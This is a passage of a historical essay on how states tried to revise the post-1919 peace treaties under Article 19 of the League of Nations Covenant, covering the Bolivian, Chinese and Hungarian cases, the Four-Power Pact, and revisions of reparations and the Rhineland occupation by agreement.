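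The Chilean jurist Alejandro Álvarez explained the thinking behind this argument to his foreign minister. He described revision at the request of the defeated side as "the German thesis". He advised that if anyone proposed a commission to study whether Chile had complied with the Treaty of Ancón, Chile should demand that it study every peace treaty, old and new. He expected that no country would then dare to sponsor Peru's request. *The Problem of Revision in International Law* (Kunz, 1939) lists a pamphlet against revising peace treaties that Álvarez published in Geneva in 1921, and another by José Carrasco on Bolivia's case before the League.

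The Assembly took up Bolivia's request soon after its second session opened on 5 September 1921. According to a cable from *The Times* reprinted in New Zealand papers, including the *Otago Witness* (*Meeting at Geneva*, 1921), the Bolivians made "dull, lengthy speeches" asking the League to rescue their country from a "semi-dependent status". Temperley (1922), however, in *The Second Year of the League*, remembered the Bolivian delegate Aramayo as dignified and calm "under painful circumstances". Peru had promised to support the claim, but its delegates had not arrived.

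Chile answered that it had carried out the treaty, so Article 19 did not apply, and that Bolivia should not use the League to recover land surrendered seventeen years earlier. One of its delegates also hinted that the League could not deal with a purely American affair. According to the correspondent in the *Auckland Star*'s *League and Treaties* (1921), the Assembly would eventually have to settle this last point, since South American delegates made up nearly a third of its members. The absence of the United States made the point more delicate. The Assembly postponed the subject.

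Chile's argument that it had carried out the treaty had some force for the cession of the coast, and Fischer Williams later raised the same point about completed transfers of territory in general. But the argument did not cover the whole treaty, because Chile still had to let Bolivian trade through. It also suited Chile because Bolivia lost either way. If Chile had performed the treaty, there was nothing left to become inapplicable, and if it had not, Bolivia's complaint was actually about a breach.

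A specially convened committee of jurists then declared Bolivia's request inadmissible. The Chilean foreign ministry printed the committee's report in Spanish, and Alfaro Martínez quotes the central passage. According to the jurists, the Assembly could not modify any treaty, because only the states that had made a treaty could modify it. The Covenant called for scrupulous respect for treaty obligations, but Article 19 let the Assembly invite members to re-examine certain treaties or international situations. It could do so for a treaty only if the treaty had become inapplicable, meaning that conditions had changed so radically since it was made, materially or morally, that applying it was no longer reasonably possible.

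Bolivia had made an obvious mistake in asking the Assembly to revise the treaty, which the Assembly had no power to do. Bolivia would have avoided this objection by asking the Assembly to advise both governments to reconsider the treaty. But the jurists did not accept Chile's broadest claim, that the League existed only to consolidate treaties. They confirmed that the Assembly could invite members to re-examine a treaty, and in that passage they made no exception for American treaties or treaties that the parties had carried out.

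The jurists' definition still left Bolivia with a weak case. It compared the situation when the parties signed with the situation afterwards, and Bolivia's main complaint was about a situation that had not changed, since it had no coast in 1904 and still had none in 1921. Bolivia could perhaps have relied on the word "morally" and argued that governments no longer accepted conquest as they had in 1904, especially after signing the Covenant. But the same argument would have opened a large share of the world's frontiers to challenge, including many that belonged to members of the Assembly.

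Bolivia withdrew its request after the report, so the Assembly never voted on whether to give advice. The *Memorial of the Government of the Plurinational State of Bolivia* (2014) lists a Chilean letter to the Assembly of 19 September 1922 and five notes between the two governments in the first months of 1923. The dispute had thus returned to direct negotiation, which Chile had wanted all along. Both claimants later stayed away from the Assembly for several years.

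### China's appeal in 1925

China had a much better case under the jurists' definition. Its "unequal treaties" with foreign powers dated mostly from the nineteenth century and imposed obligations that China still had to meet every day. The Chinese delegate, Chao-Hsin Chu, described them to the Assembly on 11 September 1925 in a speech published in *Revision of Unequal Treaties* (Chinese Delegation to the League of Nations, 1925). China could not charge more than 5 percent duty on imports, even luxuries. Chu told the delegates that they could therefore smoke the best cigars and drink the finest champagne very cheaply in China. Chinese courts also had no jurisdiction over foreigners from the treaty powers.

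Chu pointed out that the Central Powers had given up their old treaty rights in China after the war, while all but one of the countries China had sided with still had theirs. In some respects, he said, China now had a lower international status than the defeated states, none of which had foreign courts, foreign concessions or leased territories on its soil. China had raised the matter at the Paris Peace Conference, which considered the question outside its remit, and at the Washington Conference, which would not agree to any fundamental change.

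After reading out Article 19, however, Chu did not insist on a resolution. He wanted only a sympathetic atmosphere for a conference on Chinese tariffs due to open in Peking on 26 October. He said that the powers had already responded encouragingly to China's request to reconsider the treaties. The *Daily News* concluded that the negotiations would probably take place outside the League.

On 22 September Chu submitted a short text, which the president read out and the Assembly adopted without discussion. The text noted the Chinese suggestion that the Assembly might consider "the existing international conditions of China" in the spirit of the Covenant, welcomed the coming conference, and hoped "that a satisfactory solution may be reached at an early date". It did not mention Article 19 or the word "treaties". The reference to "international conditions" resembles the second half of the article,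 but the Assembly gave no advice and did not find that any treaty had become inapplicable.

Chu nevertheless told the delegates that they would be applying Article 19 for the first time. In a letter that the delegation reprinted, an admirer called the debate China's most striking diplomatic success in recent times. The text was tactful enough that every treaty power could accept it without giving up any of its rights. But in 1929 the Chinese government itself stated in a draft resolution that the Assembly had "not once" acted upon Article 19.

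### The resolution of 1929

In this draft, China proposed a committee to report on the best ways to make Article 19 effective, instead of asking for anything on a particular treaty. It suggested that the Assembly had never used the article because it lacked "the necessary assistance and advice". Of the sources used here, the New Zealand Government's *The League of Nations* (1930) gives the fullest account of what followed. The dominion's only delegate wrote the report. He could not attend every committee, so he sent a librarian from his London office to follow the legal one.

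According to this report, the Chinese delegate spoke "with the most studied moderation" but raised "a very delicate point". No one denied that members had a right to invoke Article 19. The British delegate called it an obviously necessary provision that belonged to the League's long-term development. Germany supported China, and so did Hungary, which never filed a request of its own. Both considered the article a necessary complement to Article 10.

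The Belgian delegate answered that the Assembly had already discussed the question in 1921 and did not need a committee to study it. Three years earlier, Belgium had pointed China to Article 19 as the proper procedure for revising treaties. Now it proposed that the Assembly merely affirm any state's right to bring forward a treaty it considered inapplicable, and decide in each case whether the article applied. The Assembly had not voted on the jurists' opinion in 1921, but Belgium could use that year's discussion to avoid reopening the matter.

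A subcommittee needed many meetings to find a text that everyone could accept. The result was much closer to the Belgian proposal than to the Chinese one, and it did not create the committee China had requested. The Assembly declared that a member could "on its own responsibility" bring a case before it if the application's terms were "in conformity with Article 19". The Assembly would then discuss the application and give advice if it thought fit.

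The chairman of the subcommittee explained that the words "on its own responsibility" emphasised the grave responsibility a state would incur by bringing a case. To conform with Article 19, the applicant had to explain why its case fell within the article. Other speakers stressed that the Assembly could only advise, so a successful applicant could hope at most for moral support.

Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, the allies of the Little Entente, declared that they accepted the resolution only because it did not go beyond Article 19, and several South American states did the same. Chile maintained that only a complete change of circumstances since a treaty was made could justify an application. The Peruvian delegate said that a state that refused the League's advice would create a threat of war, and that the Covenant's articles on disputes would then apply. Belgium replied that no country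 could be compelled to submit treaty revision to arbitration.

The resolution helped claimants a little. It confirmed that a member could apply without first getting the other party's consent, and it made it harder to argue, as Chile had in 1920, that the League had no business dealing with such requests. But it did not define "inapplicable" or settle the voting dispute. The debate also showed any government considering an application how many members would oppose it and that they would blame it for the trouble. No state is known to have made a formal application under the new procedure.

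### What could still count as inapplicable

Governments that opposed revision had an interest in reading "inapplicable" as narrowly as possible. If a treaty were inapplicable only when no one could perform it, China's tariff treaties would fail the test, because its customs officers were collecting the 5 percent duty every day. The limit on the German army would also fail, since Germany was able to observe it. The test would still cover a payment that a debtor was unable to make, or a clause that depended on an institution that no longer existed.

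The plebiscite in Tacna and Arica shows a further problem with this test. In June 1926, the commission organising the vote, led by the American general William Lassiter, declared that it could not hold a free and fair one. Lassiter blamed the Chilean authorities. If impossibility is the test, a state can make a treaty inapplicable by obstructing it, but has no case if it performs its obligations faithfully.

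The narrow meaning would also have made this half of Article 19 almost useless, because impossibility of fulfilment is already on Kunz's list of the ways treaties end under ordinary international law. Kunz also notes that German writers distinguished it from *Unzumutbarkeit*, which describes an obligation that a party could perform but cannot reasonably be expected to. The jurists of 1921 came closer to this second idea, because they asked whether applying a treaty was still reasonably possible and allowed for moral as well as material change.

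The two standards give quite different results for the main grievances of the period:

| Grievance | If performance must be impossible | On the jurists' wording of 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia's loss of its coast | Not eligible; the transfer was complete | Weak; little had changed since 1904 |
| The Tacna and Arica plebiscite | Arguable from 1926 | Arguable, though Peru could equally demand performance |
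| China's tariff limit and foreign courts | Not eligible | Strong; conditions had changed greatly |
| Reparations beyond Germany's means | Eligible if Germany proved that it could not pay | Eligible on the same proof, and possibly on less |
| The limit on the German army | Not eligible | Arguable; the other powers had not disarmed as Germany expected |
| Hungary's frontiers | Not eligible; the transfers were complete | Weak; the grievance dated from the treaty itself |

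The limits on the German army are a difficult case because Germany complained partly that circumstances had not changed. The Allies had linked German disarmament to a general reduction in armaments that never happened. To satisfy the jurists, Germany would have had to argue that this failure had itself transformed the moral basis of the treaty. That argument is plausible, but it is not clear that the jurists had this kind of change in mind.

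Claims to move a frontier are weak under either standard. Hungary, or Germany in the case of the Polish Corridor, would have had to rely on the other half of Article 19, on dangerous international conditions. The three claimants had hardly tested that half. Bolivia alleged a threat of war but asked the Assembly to revise a treaty, and China accepted a text about its "international conditions" that contained no advice. A European government that wanted to move a frontier therefore had no favourable precedent.

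Bolivia's later filings show that it exchanged notes with Chile in 1950 and negotiated again from 1975, but it never recovered a coast. In 2013 it took Chile to the International Court of Justice, arguing that Chile had bound itself since the 1904 treaty to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the Pacific. It did not ask for the treaty to be revised. On 1 October 2018 the Court ruled by twelve votes to three that Chile had no such obligation.

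## Why the defenders of the settlement refused revision

In 1921 Chile told the Assembly that revising one treaty would justify revising all the others. The European states that had gained territory in 1919 and 1920 thought much the same. Broadly, they argued that reopening one frontier would unsettle every other, and that a state that won a concession would be in a stronger position to demand the next one. They added that no outside power had promised to defend what was left after a concession. In their view, Article 10 of the Covenant already promised League members their territory, so they had no reason to discuss giving any of it up.

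No government seems to have set out this whole argument in one document. Different people made different parts of it, and some of them admitted that particular frontiers were wrong.

### The argument and the replies to it

David Hunter Miller, the American lawyer who had objected to Wilson's plan for changing borders, gave the most detailed account of why reopening frontiers would be unsettling. In *The Geneva Protocol* (1925), he wrote that people get used to a frontier and business soon adjusts to it, however absurd the line. His example was the Swiss border around Geneva, where customs rules let cows graze in one country and be milked in the other. He thought a standing procedure for changing frontiers would destroy this stability, and that almost any place to live was better than one whose nationality might change within five years.

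He also doubted that anyone could keep such a procedure to a few deserving cases. An Englishman might want it for Macedonia, he wrote, but would never let British Columbia use it to join the United States. Plebiscites would not solve the problem, because whoever drew the voting area would largely decide the result. Nobody could say how long a result should last, or whether a majority of one was enough. Language statistics were also a poor guide. By the Allies' figures, Poles outnumbered Germans in Upper Silesia by almost two to one, but the inhabitants voted for Germany by 717,122 to 483,514.

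Revisionists replied that they were complaining about particular injustices. In 1920 Hungary had asked for votes in the lands it was losing, which did not require reviewing every border in Europe. Miller's own opinions partly supported this reply, since he thought taking some of Bulgaria's land, especially Western Thrace, was "utterly indefensible". The vote at Sopron in 1921 had also moved a border without unsettling any others. But that border was new, and it lay between two defeated states. Hungary's main claims were against Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, and a concession by any one of them would have been a precedent against the other two. Those three governments had good reason to fear that one revision would lead to others, though the argument is less convincing as a general rule.

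On 13 April 1933, ten weeks after Hitler became German chancellor, Sir Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons that concessions to Germany had achieved nothing. Chamberlain had negotiated the Locarno agreements as foreign secretary. "We have revised and revised and what have we got for it?" he asked, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. He could not name one concession that had improved feeling in Germany.

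Clement Attlee, speaking for the Labour opposition, believed that the treaties should be revised, provided that all the countries concerned took part. He agreed with Chamberlain that this was the wrong moment, and he opposed "the yielding to Hitler and force what was denied to Stresemann and reason" (Hansard, 1933). Gustav Stresemann, Germany's foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, had pursued revision by negotiation. But Attlee also gave the western democracies much of the blame for the collapse of democracy in Germany, because he thought their refusal of Stresemann's claims had helped Hitler's rise.

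Chamberlain's evidence was weaker than it sounded. The concessions to Germany before 1933 had mostly concerned reparations and the occupation of the Rhineland, so they could not show how Germany would have behaved after a settlement of its eastern frontier. But Stresemann had given Poland grounds for suspicion. In a private letter to the former crown prince in September 1925, he listed the recovery of Danzig and the Polish Corridor and a change to the border in Upper Silesia among Germany's future tasks. The letter became public in 1932. Even if a German government had promised to stop after one change, it could not have bound its successors, a difficulty that later writers call a commitment problem.

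The French government tied any revision to security. Hull's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* encloses a French account of talks with British ministers in Paris on 21 March 1933, which the French ambassador had given him in Washington. The French ministers insisted on treating revision and German rearmament together with security, because a state that gave up a border district might also lose a railway or a defensible line. It would then depend more on allies who had made no new promises.

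Revisionists could answer that they were willing to renounce force in return. In December 1932 Germany had joined Britain, France, Italy and the United States in a declaration that linked equality in armaments to a promise not to settle disputes by force. When MPs jeered at this promise in the April debate, Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald said that if no one believed it, "we had better believe no one", though he admitted that he was sometimes almost driven to believing no one himself. The defenders had the better of this argument, because a promise from the claimant was a poor substitute for a guarantee from someone else. In April 1935 Germany refused to join any pact with "more or less automatic obligations for military assistance", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Left bank of the Rhine*.

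Their argument from Article 10 was weaker because, as Struycken had pointed out in 1921, the article did not make frontiers permanent. Miller agreed that the League did not prevent a change by agreement. Article 10 therefore entitled Romania to refuse Hungary's request for land, but it did not make the request improper. Supporters of the settlement tended to blur this distinction, and the clearest example is an official report on the Geneva Protocol of 1924.

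### The Geneva Protocol

On 2 October 1924 the Assembly unanimously recommended the Geneva Protocol, a treaty for the peaceful settlement of disputes. Its supporters wanted to close a gap in the Covenant. Under Article 15, if the Council could not agree on a report about a dispute, members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice", including war. The Protocol would have sent such disputes to binding arbitration and banned war except to resist aggression or with the League's agreement.

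Edvard Beneš, the foreign minister of Czechoslovakia, and Nikolaos Politis, a Greek jurist and diplomat, wrote the report that explained the Protocol to the Assembly, which Miller reprints. They listed the disputes that would stay outside the new system, including those "which aim at revising treaties and international acts in force". They grouped these with disputes that would "jeopardise the existing territorial integrity of signatory States". Article 10 uses "territorial integrity" for what members had to protect from attack, but here the phrase covered even a peaceful request for land.

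When a proposal was made to write this exception into the Protocol itself, two committees unanimously decided that it was superfluous, because compulsory arbitration so obviously could not apply to claims for treaty revision. They had a good legal reason, since an arbitrator normally decides what the parties' rights are under existing law, and a claimant asking for revision usually admits that the law is against it. The political reason was at least as strong, because no state that held disputed land would have let arbitrators give it away. Both authors represented countries in that position. Greece held Western Thrace. Czechoslovakia was the only state that had ratified the Protocol when Miller wrote his foreword in December 1924.

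The Protocol would have taken away a revisionist state's last lawful route to war over a treaty without giving it any new way of changing the treaty. The state could still raise the matter for discussion under Articles 11 and 19, "but that is all", as Miller put it. He thought this was right and opposed going any further. He also noticed that if Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria accepted the Protocol, they would be agreeing not to use force against frontiers that the victors had imposed on them by force.

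The Protocol did offer these countries something on disarmament. It could come into force only when a general conference had adopted a plan for reducing armaments, and it would lapse if the members failed to carry out the plan. But it never took effect. Britain's new Conservative government rejected it in March 1925, mainly to avoid such wide obligations to enforce the peace.

### Locarno and the eastern frontiers

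Britain preferred the guarantee limited to western Europe that Germany had proposed in February 1925. In the Locarno agreements that October, Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another across their common frontiers, and Germany accepted the demilitarised Rhineland. Britain and Italy guaranteed these arrangements.

Germany's eastern neighbours got much less. Germany signed arbitration treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia but did not accept their frontiers as final, and only France promised to help defend them. That February, Chamberlain had written to the British ambassador in Paris that no British government would ever risk the bones of a British grenadier for the Polish Corridor.

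Germany had kept its claim alive, but the arbitration treaties still did not open a way to revision. Their preambles declare that a state's rights cannot change without its consent, so Poland could refuse to discuss the Corridor just as it could under Article 19. Locarno also weakened the argument that all the frontiers depended on one another, because Britain had publicly treated the Rhine as worth defending and left the Vistula to others. Any Polish government that considered a concession could now see that Britain would not guarantee the new border either.

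Germans disagreed about how much they had given up. Count Kuno von Westarp, a leading conservative nationalist, opposed Germany's entry into the League in a Reichstag speech on 27 January 1926. He asked whether the agreements, read with Article 10, amounted to a renunciation of "German land and people" (*Kuno von Westarp's Reichstag Speech against Joining the League of Nations*, 1926). He did not claim that they did, and he accepted that the German government could defend its own interpretation, but he warned that foreign governments had a different one.

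Stresemann expected better relations with France to lead eventually to talks about the east. In a study of Stresemann's policy, Péter Hevő concludes that Stresemann overestimated how much Locarno could help with revision. Locarno gave France the security it wanted on the Rhine, but French ministers did not become noticeably more willing to press Poland to give up land. France valued Poland and Czechoslovakia as allies because they could threaten Germany from the east, and a smaller Poland would have been less useful.

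### Hungary and the Millerand letter

Hungary believed it had received a more specific promise than Article 19. On 6 May 1920 Alexandre Millerand, the French prime minister and president of the peace conference, sent the Hungarian delegation the final terms with a covering letter. The letter rejected Hungary's demands but suggested that small corrections might be possible once the commissions that would mark out the frontier on the ground had begun work.

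A speech in the Hungarian parliament, printed in *Papers and Documents relating to the Foreign Relations of Hungary* (1939), describes the procedure. If a commission found part of the border so unjust that the general European interest required a correction, it could report this to the Council of the League. If an interested party then asked for help, the Council could offer its good offices, meaning it would try to bring the two sides to an agreement. This was better for Hungary than Article 19 because an official commission could start the process and Hungary did not need the votes of the whole Assembly. But the commissions were supposed to correct local mistakes, and the Council still could not compel Romania or Czechoslovakia to accept a change.

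The Hungarian government had some reason to hope for more, because it was also negotiating separately with France. Around the time of the treaty, it offered a group of French companies major economic concessions. According to Polgár, in *The Polish-Soviet War and the Revision 1920*, it received in return a French declaration that it understood to allow partial territorial revision. Hungarian diplomats used the declaration to seek the return of Sub-Carpathia, which would have given Hungary a border with Poland. The French foreign ministry was more interested in bringing Poland, Hungary and Romania together, which was hard to reconcile with taking land from Romania.

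According to Rubicon's *From the Treaty of Trianon to the Boundary Stones*, the commissions did not start marking out the borders in detail until mid-1921, and there were no substantial changes in the meantime. Hungary had already begun to worry about who would decide disputed points. On 13 December 1920, its foreign ministry sent a telegram asking its representative in Paris how the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of the victorious powers, had acquired this authority. The ministry insisted that, in Hungary's case, the covering letter had given such matters to the League. In 1923 the League Council returned the villages of Somoskő and Somoskőújfalu from Czechoslovakia to Hungary, but no Hungarian town or large district changed hands in this way.

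Millerand's letter thus had the opposite effect from the one the Allies probably intended. They wanted to make the treaty easier to sign, but Hungarian governments could afterwards say that the victors had conceded that the frontier might be unjust and then refused to correct it. The letter does not support the stronger version of this complaint, because it never promised to return the three million Hungarian-speakers whom the treaty had placed in other states.

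Hungary's campaign became much louder in 1927. In June Lord Rothermere, the British newspaper owner, published an article in the *Daily Mail* calling for the return of the mainly Hungarian districts just across the border, and that summer Hungarian organisations founded a Revisionist League. Many Hungarians still wanted all of pre-war Hungary back, not only the districts in Rothermere's more moderate proposal. This helped Hungary's neighbours, who could reasonably ask whether Hungary would accept the border districts as a final settlement, since no Hungarian government was likely to say that it would.

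The Little Entente existed largely to prevent Hungary from dealing with Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia one at a time. In February 1933 the three allies created a permanent council and agreed to coordinate their foreign policies. Together they were far stronger than Hungary, whose army the peace treaty limited to 35,000 men. They faced little danger in refusing Hungary as long as no great power took up its claims.

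### Mussolini's Four-Power Pact

Mussolini took up the question a month later, in March 1933, when MacDonald and his foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, visited him in Rome. He proposed a pact between Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Under the first draft, as summarised in Hull's French memorandum, the four powers would work together for peace and act so that the rest of Europe adopted the same policy. They would accept the principle that treaties could be revised as the Covenant provided. Germany would reach equality in armaments by stages, with the agreement of the other three, and the same would apply to Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria.

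A version printed in the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* on 31 March limited revision to cases that might otherwise produce "critical situations", according to *Seeking World Peace*, a press report in New Zealand. The wording added little to Article 19, which already covered dangerous conditions, but the proposed membership alarmed the smaller states. Two of the four powers wanted changes, and all four would have endorsed revision before asking the states that held the land to cooperate.

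*Revision of Europe's Treaties a Leading and Baffling Issue* (Callender 1933) reported from London that the Little Entente countries saw themselves as "prospective victims" of the plan and quickly issued warnings. Nicolae Titulescu, Romania's foreign minister, went to Paris to speak for all three. TIME's *International No Menace* reported him as saying it was unthinkable for France to join the pact while it involved treaty revision. Poland had even more to fear, since the Corridor was the most obvious German demand. Poland had a larger population than any member of the Little Entente but no seat among the four powers, and it held that it would not be bound by decisions about Polish interests made without it.

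Attlee understood their fear. He reminded the Commons that when the great powers met in the nineteenth century, they had often settled their differences by dividing up someone else's territory. Chamberlain added that the sponsors of revision were offering none of their own territory. Mussolini still opposed a union between Germany and Austria, and he did not propose to return South Tyrol. MacDonald had indignantly rejected the idea of giving back Tanganyika. It was the largest of Germany's former colonies, with about five million inhabitants in 1931, and Britain governed it under a League mandate, according to the U.S. Department of State.

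The French government disliked the plan but did not want to isolate itself by rejecting it. Prime Minister Édouard Daladier was talking to a journalist when the draft reached him, and he handed it over with the remark, "That's what you get when MacDonald travels around Europe." *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State*, an American dispatch based on diplomatic gossip in Rome, is the source of the story. Officially, French ministers told the British that it was dangerous to use Article 19 before there was a procedure for applying it. This was awkward, because France's allies had accepted the 1929 resolution only on the ground that it added nothing to the article.

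France then set about changing the text. British, French and German drafts followed Mussolini's original in turn. Long heard that Mussolini accepted every change because his one aim was "to get something done". According to an American envoy's report in *The Chargé in Great Britain (Atherton) to the Secretary of State*, Dino Grandi, the Italian ambassador in London, said that by May Mussolini was ready to accept the French text, while Germany was asking for serious amendments that none of the other three powers would support. The French version also satisfied the Little Entente, whose permanent council accepted it at the end of May.

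Henry de Jouvenel, who had told the Assembly in 1924 that the treaties were France's law, was now the French ambassador in Rome and one of the pact's keenest supporters. He went to Paris without permission to win over French politicians. He also argued in public that the pact was harmless because the four powers already ran the League.

On 7 June 1933, representatives of the four governments initialled a final text that no longer included the promise to support revision. According to the Timaru Herald's *Four Power Pact Accepted* (1933), the parties agreed only to examine Articles 10, 16 and 19 of the Covenant, through the regular organs of the League, with a view to applying them. Because Article 10 contained the guarantee and Article 16 provided for sanctions against a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant, any discussion of making revision easier would have led directly to discussion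 of strengthening the guarantee. France could accept this because it matched its own view that revision had to wait for security. Mussolini's supporters got a reference to Article 19 but no commitment to use it.

TIME's *Italy Peace Declared* called the resulting Four-Power Pact "emasculated beyond recognition". The four governments signed it on 15 July 1933, but the UK Parliament's *Agreement of Understanding and Co-Operation (four Power Pact)* (1933) lists only Britain's ratification, on 16 September, and gives no date of entry into force. Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference four weeks after Britain ratified.

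The episode showed that the smaller states could defeat revision even when a great power proposed it and Britain was sympathetic, as long as France stood by them. It also gave some support to the revisionists' complaint that their opponents would accept no procedure. Those opponents had objected to a forum of four great powers because it bypassed the League, although the League had avoided the subject of revision for thirteen years.

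### Britain between the camps

Britain was the most likely source of support for peaceful revision, because it had no alliance with Poland or the Little Entente and many of its politicians thought the treaties too harsh. MacDonald told the Commons in April 1933 that revision would take place in the League and through its machinery, and that the small powers concerned would have "just as much to say as the large Powers". *Four-Power Pact*, a press summary, reported that Simon repeated in a despatch on the final pact that it was not "rival or competing machinery" to the League's.

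This assurance solved one problem but recreated another, because if Poland had as much say as Germany, it could refuse revision. The Assembly's voting rule would probably have allowed it to do so alone. The British government did not explain what would happen if Poland refused. It was unwilling to force a concession on Poland or to reward one with a guarantee of the remaining frontier. Chamberlain sensibly advised ministers not to use the word "revision" until they could define its limits, but the government never quite followed this advice.

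Hitler's treatment of his opponents and of German Jews made the question of revision harder. Hansard's *Peace Treaties* records a motion by Josiah Wedgwood, a Labour MP, to break off any talks on revision with Germany until Germany restored "law, order, and civilised treatment of prisoners". MacDonald gave it no parliamentary time. Attlee and Chamberlain both argued that no one should transfer a minority to a government that persecuted its own minorities. This objection was new and powerful, but it does not explain the refusals of the previous decade, when Germany was a parliamentary democracy.

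By 21 December 1933, one MP thought British opinion had shifted substantially towards revision. He argued that the post-war settlement was the real obstacle to disarmament (Hansard, 1933). Germany had already given notice that it was leaving the League, and could hardly be expected to use Article 19.

### Why Germany and Hungary never filed a request

Germany sat in the Assembly for seven years and Hungary for much longer, but neither made a formal request under Article 19. The evidence for their reasons is mostly indirect. The reservations that many governments made in 1929 support Potter's view that the claimants expected to lose the vote. A defeat would have been worse for them than making no request, because Poland or Romania could have cited it for years as proof that the League had examined the frontier and found nothing wrong.

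Germany and Hungary also needed help from the states they would have had to accuse. Allied troops remained in the Rhineland until 1930, and Germany needed French agreement to get them out early or to reduce its reparations. Hungary needed foreign money to stabilise its currency, and a claim to two thirds of its pre-war territory would have hurt its chances of getting credit. In 1923 its representative assured the Council that Hungary was firmly resolved to conform entirely to the peace treaty, according to the League's *Official Journal*. The next year the League arranged a loan, which Varga (2021) considers an important reason for the success of Prime Minister István Bethlen's recovery programme.

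Hungary did take narrower disputes to Geneva. Romania had expropriated the estates of landowners in Transylvania who had chosen Hungarian citizenship, and Hungary wanted a tribunal to decide whether this breached the peace treaty. The Council tried to settle the matter politically instead. TIME's *The League of Nations Threats* reports that Bethlen then threatened to declare the Treaty of Trianon "inoperative" if the League refused to adjudicate. The word was very close to Article 19's "inapplicable", but he was threatening to act alone and did not apply to the Assembly. Hungary could not get judges to decide even a dispute about compensation, so it had little reason to expect that it could get a frontier changed.

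A formal request would also have caused trouble at home. The government would have had to specify which land it wanted back, and leaving out any lost territory would have looked like renouncing it. Westarp's speech shows how quickly nationalists raised that suspicion. The request would also have shown neighbouring governments exactly what to prepare against. General complaints about injustice kept the issue under discussion without either risk.

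By 1930 some Hungarians had stopped regarding Article 19 as a real option. The foreign affairs journal Magyar külpolitika (1930) claimed that the article had been one of the inducements to sign the peace treaty. It said that Count Apponyi, who led the Hungarian delegation in 1920, had taken the article to offer some hope of revision, and that the Allied prime ministers had not contradicted him. The journal complained of the article's "unanimous cancellation", perhaps meaning the Assembly's resolution of the previous year. This was an exaggeration, since the article was still in force and the resolution had confirmed Hungary's right to apply.

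Because Germany and Hungary never applied under Article 19, no status quo power ever had to vote against a definite proposal or explain its vote, and nobody can now be sure how the Assembly would have responded to a modest one. Sir Robert Gower, a Conservative MP who supported Hungary, later asked the government whether the League had ever considered revising the territorial terms of Trianon under the article. Hansard's *Treaty of Trianon* records the one-sentence reply from Viscount Cranborne, a junior Foreign Office minister from 1935 to 1938: "No such consideration has been given."

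## Treaties revised by agreement without Article 19

Cranborne's answer was accurate, but it covered only Article 19. Between 1924 and 1938 governments agreed outside the Assembly to cut Germany's reparations, end the occupation of the Rhineland early, let Turkey fortify the Straits, and let Bulgaria and Hungary rearm. Peaceful change was therefore possible, but the record suggests that no European state gave up land by agreement if it wanted to keep it.

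### Reparations, 1921 to 1932

The Treaty of Versailles made Germany liable for war damage but did not set the sum. In the spring of 1921 the Allies set it at 132 billion gold marks. The US State Department's *Certain Treaties for execution or modification of the treaty of peace* includes their schedule of payments, dated 5 May, among its agreements. Germany accepted the schedule because the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its main coal and steel district. The total was partly for show, since some 82 billion was in bonds that the Allies could issue only once Germany could afford the payments on them. The debt that anyone seriously expected to collect was nearer 50 billion.

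France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, after Germany fell behind with reparations deliveries of coal and timber. The occupation was expensive for both sides, and the following year a committee under the American banker Charles Dawes worked out easier terms for reparations. Another American, Owen Young, led the committee that replaced those terms in 1929.

| Settlement | What Germany had to pay |
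|---|---|
| London schedule, 1921 | 132 billion gold marks, of which about 50 billion was a serious demand |
| Dawes Plan, 1924 | Total unchanged; 1 billion gold marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion in the fifth |
| Young Plan, 1929 | 59 annual payments averaging about 2 billion reichsmarks, worth about 37 billion in 1929 |
| Lausanne, 1932 | A final 3 billion reichsmarks in bonds |

One reichsmark equalled one gold mark, so the Lausanne agreement cut the Young Plan debt by more than nine tenths. Payment of the remaining 3 billion was doubtful, because Germany did not have to issue the bonds for three years and the creditors privately agreed not to ratify until the United States reduced their own war debts. The United States refused, the creditors never ratified the agreement, and Germany never paid the 3 billion.

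Reparations were easier to revise than other disputed terms because Article 234 of the treaty required the Reparation Commission to consider Germany's capacity to pay "from time to time". The Commission could postpone payments or change their form, but it needed the governments' authority to cancel any. The Dawes settlement made use of this. The London agreement of August 1924 (FCDO, *Agreement between the Allied Governments and the German Government*, 1924) added a procedure for disputes but kept the Commission's power of interpretation under the treaty. Creditors could also accept less money without implying anything about a border. Germany could also default, which worried the foreign banks that had lent it money after 1924.

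German governments disliked the wording of the reparation clauses as well as the cost. In Article 231 Germany accepted responsibility for the loss and damage that its aggression had caused. The US State Department's *Section I.—General Provisions (Art. 231 to 244)* notes that it was German policy to interpret this as the "war-guilt article". At Lausanne the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, asked the Allies to drop the article, but they kept it while giving up nearly all the money.

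### The Rhineland and "equality of rights"

The peace treaty let Allied troops occupy the Rhineland for fifteen years from January 1920, with a withdrawal in three stages. Under Article 431, the troops would withdraw immediately if Germany met all its obligations sooner, but the British government held that Germany could not claim this as a right while it still owed reparations. Stresemann therefore had to bargain for an early withdrawal. At The Hague in August 1929, Germany accepted the Young Plan in principle, and Britain, France and Belgium agreed to leave. The last French troops left on 30 June 1930, about four and a half years early.

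France's occupation of the Rhineland became less useful for bargaining with each year of delay, because its troops would have had to leave in January 1935 whatever Germany did. The permanent ban on German troops and fortifications there stayed in place until Hitler broke it in 1936.

The limits on German armaments were harder to revise. In the summer of 1932 Germany stopped attending the Disarmament Conference and said that it would return only if the other powers recognised its equal rights. It came back after Britain, France and Italy promised it "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations" in a declaration of December 1932. The wording suited both sides, since Germans could stress the equality and the French could stress the security, but it changed none of the limits in the peace treaty. US State Department notes record little progress on a formula after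 Hitler took office in January 1933. When Germany walked out again in October 1933, it complained that the conference could not satisfy its "recognized claim to equality of rights". The president of the conference replied that the programme then under study provided for exactly that.

The parties to the declaration agreed to revise the military clauses but never settled the terms. The declaration is weak evidence that these clauses could be changed by consent, though it shows that by the end of 1932 the victors no longer defended permanent inequality in principle.

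### Why the Saar does not count

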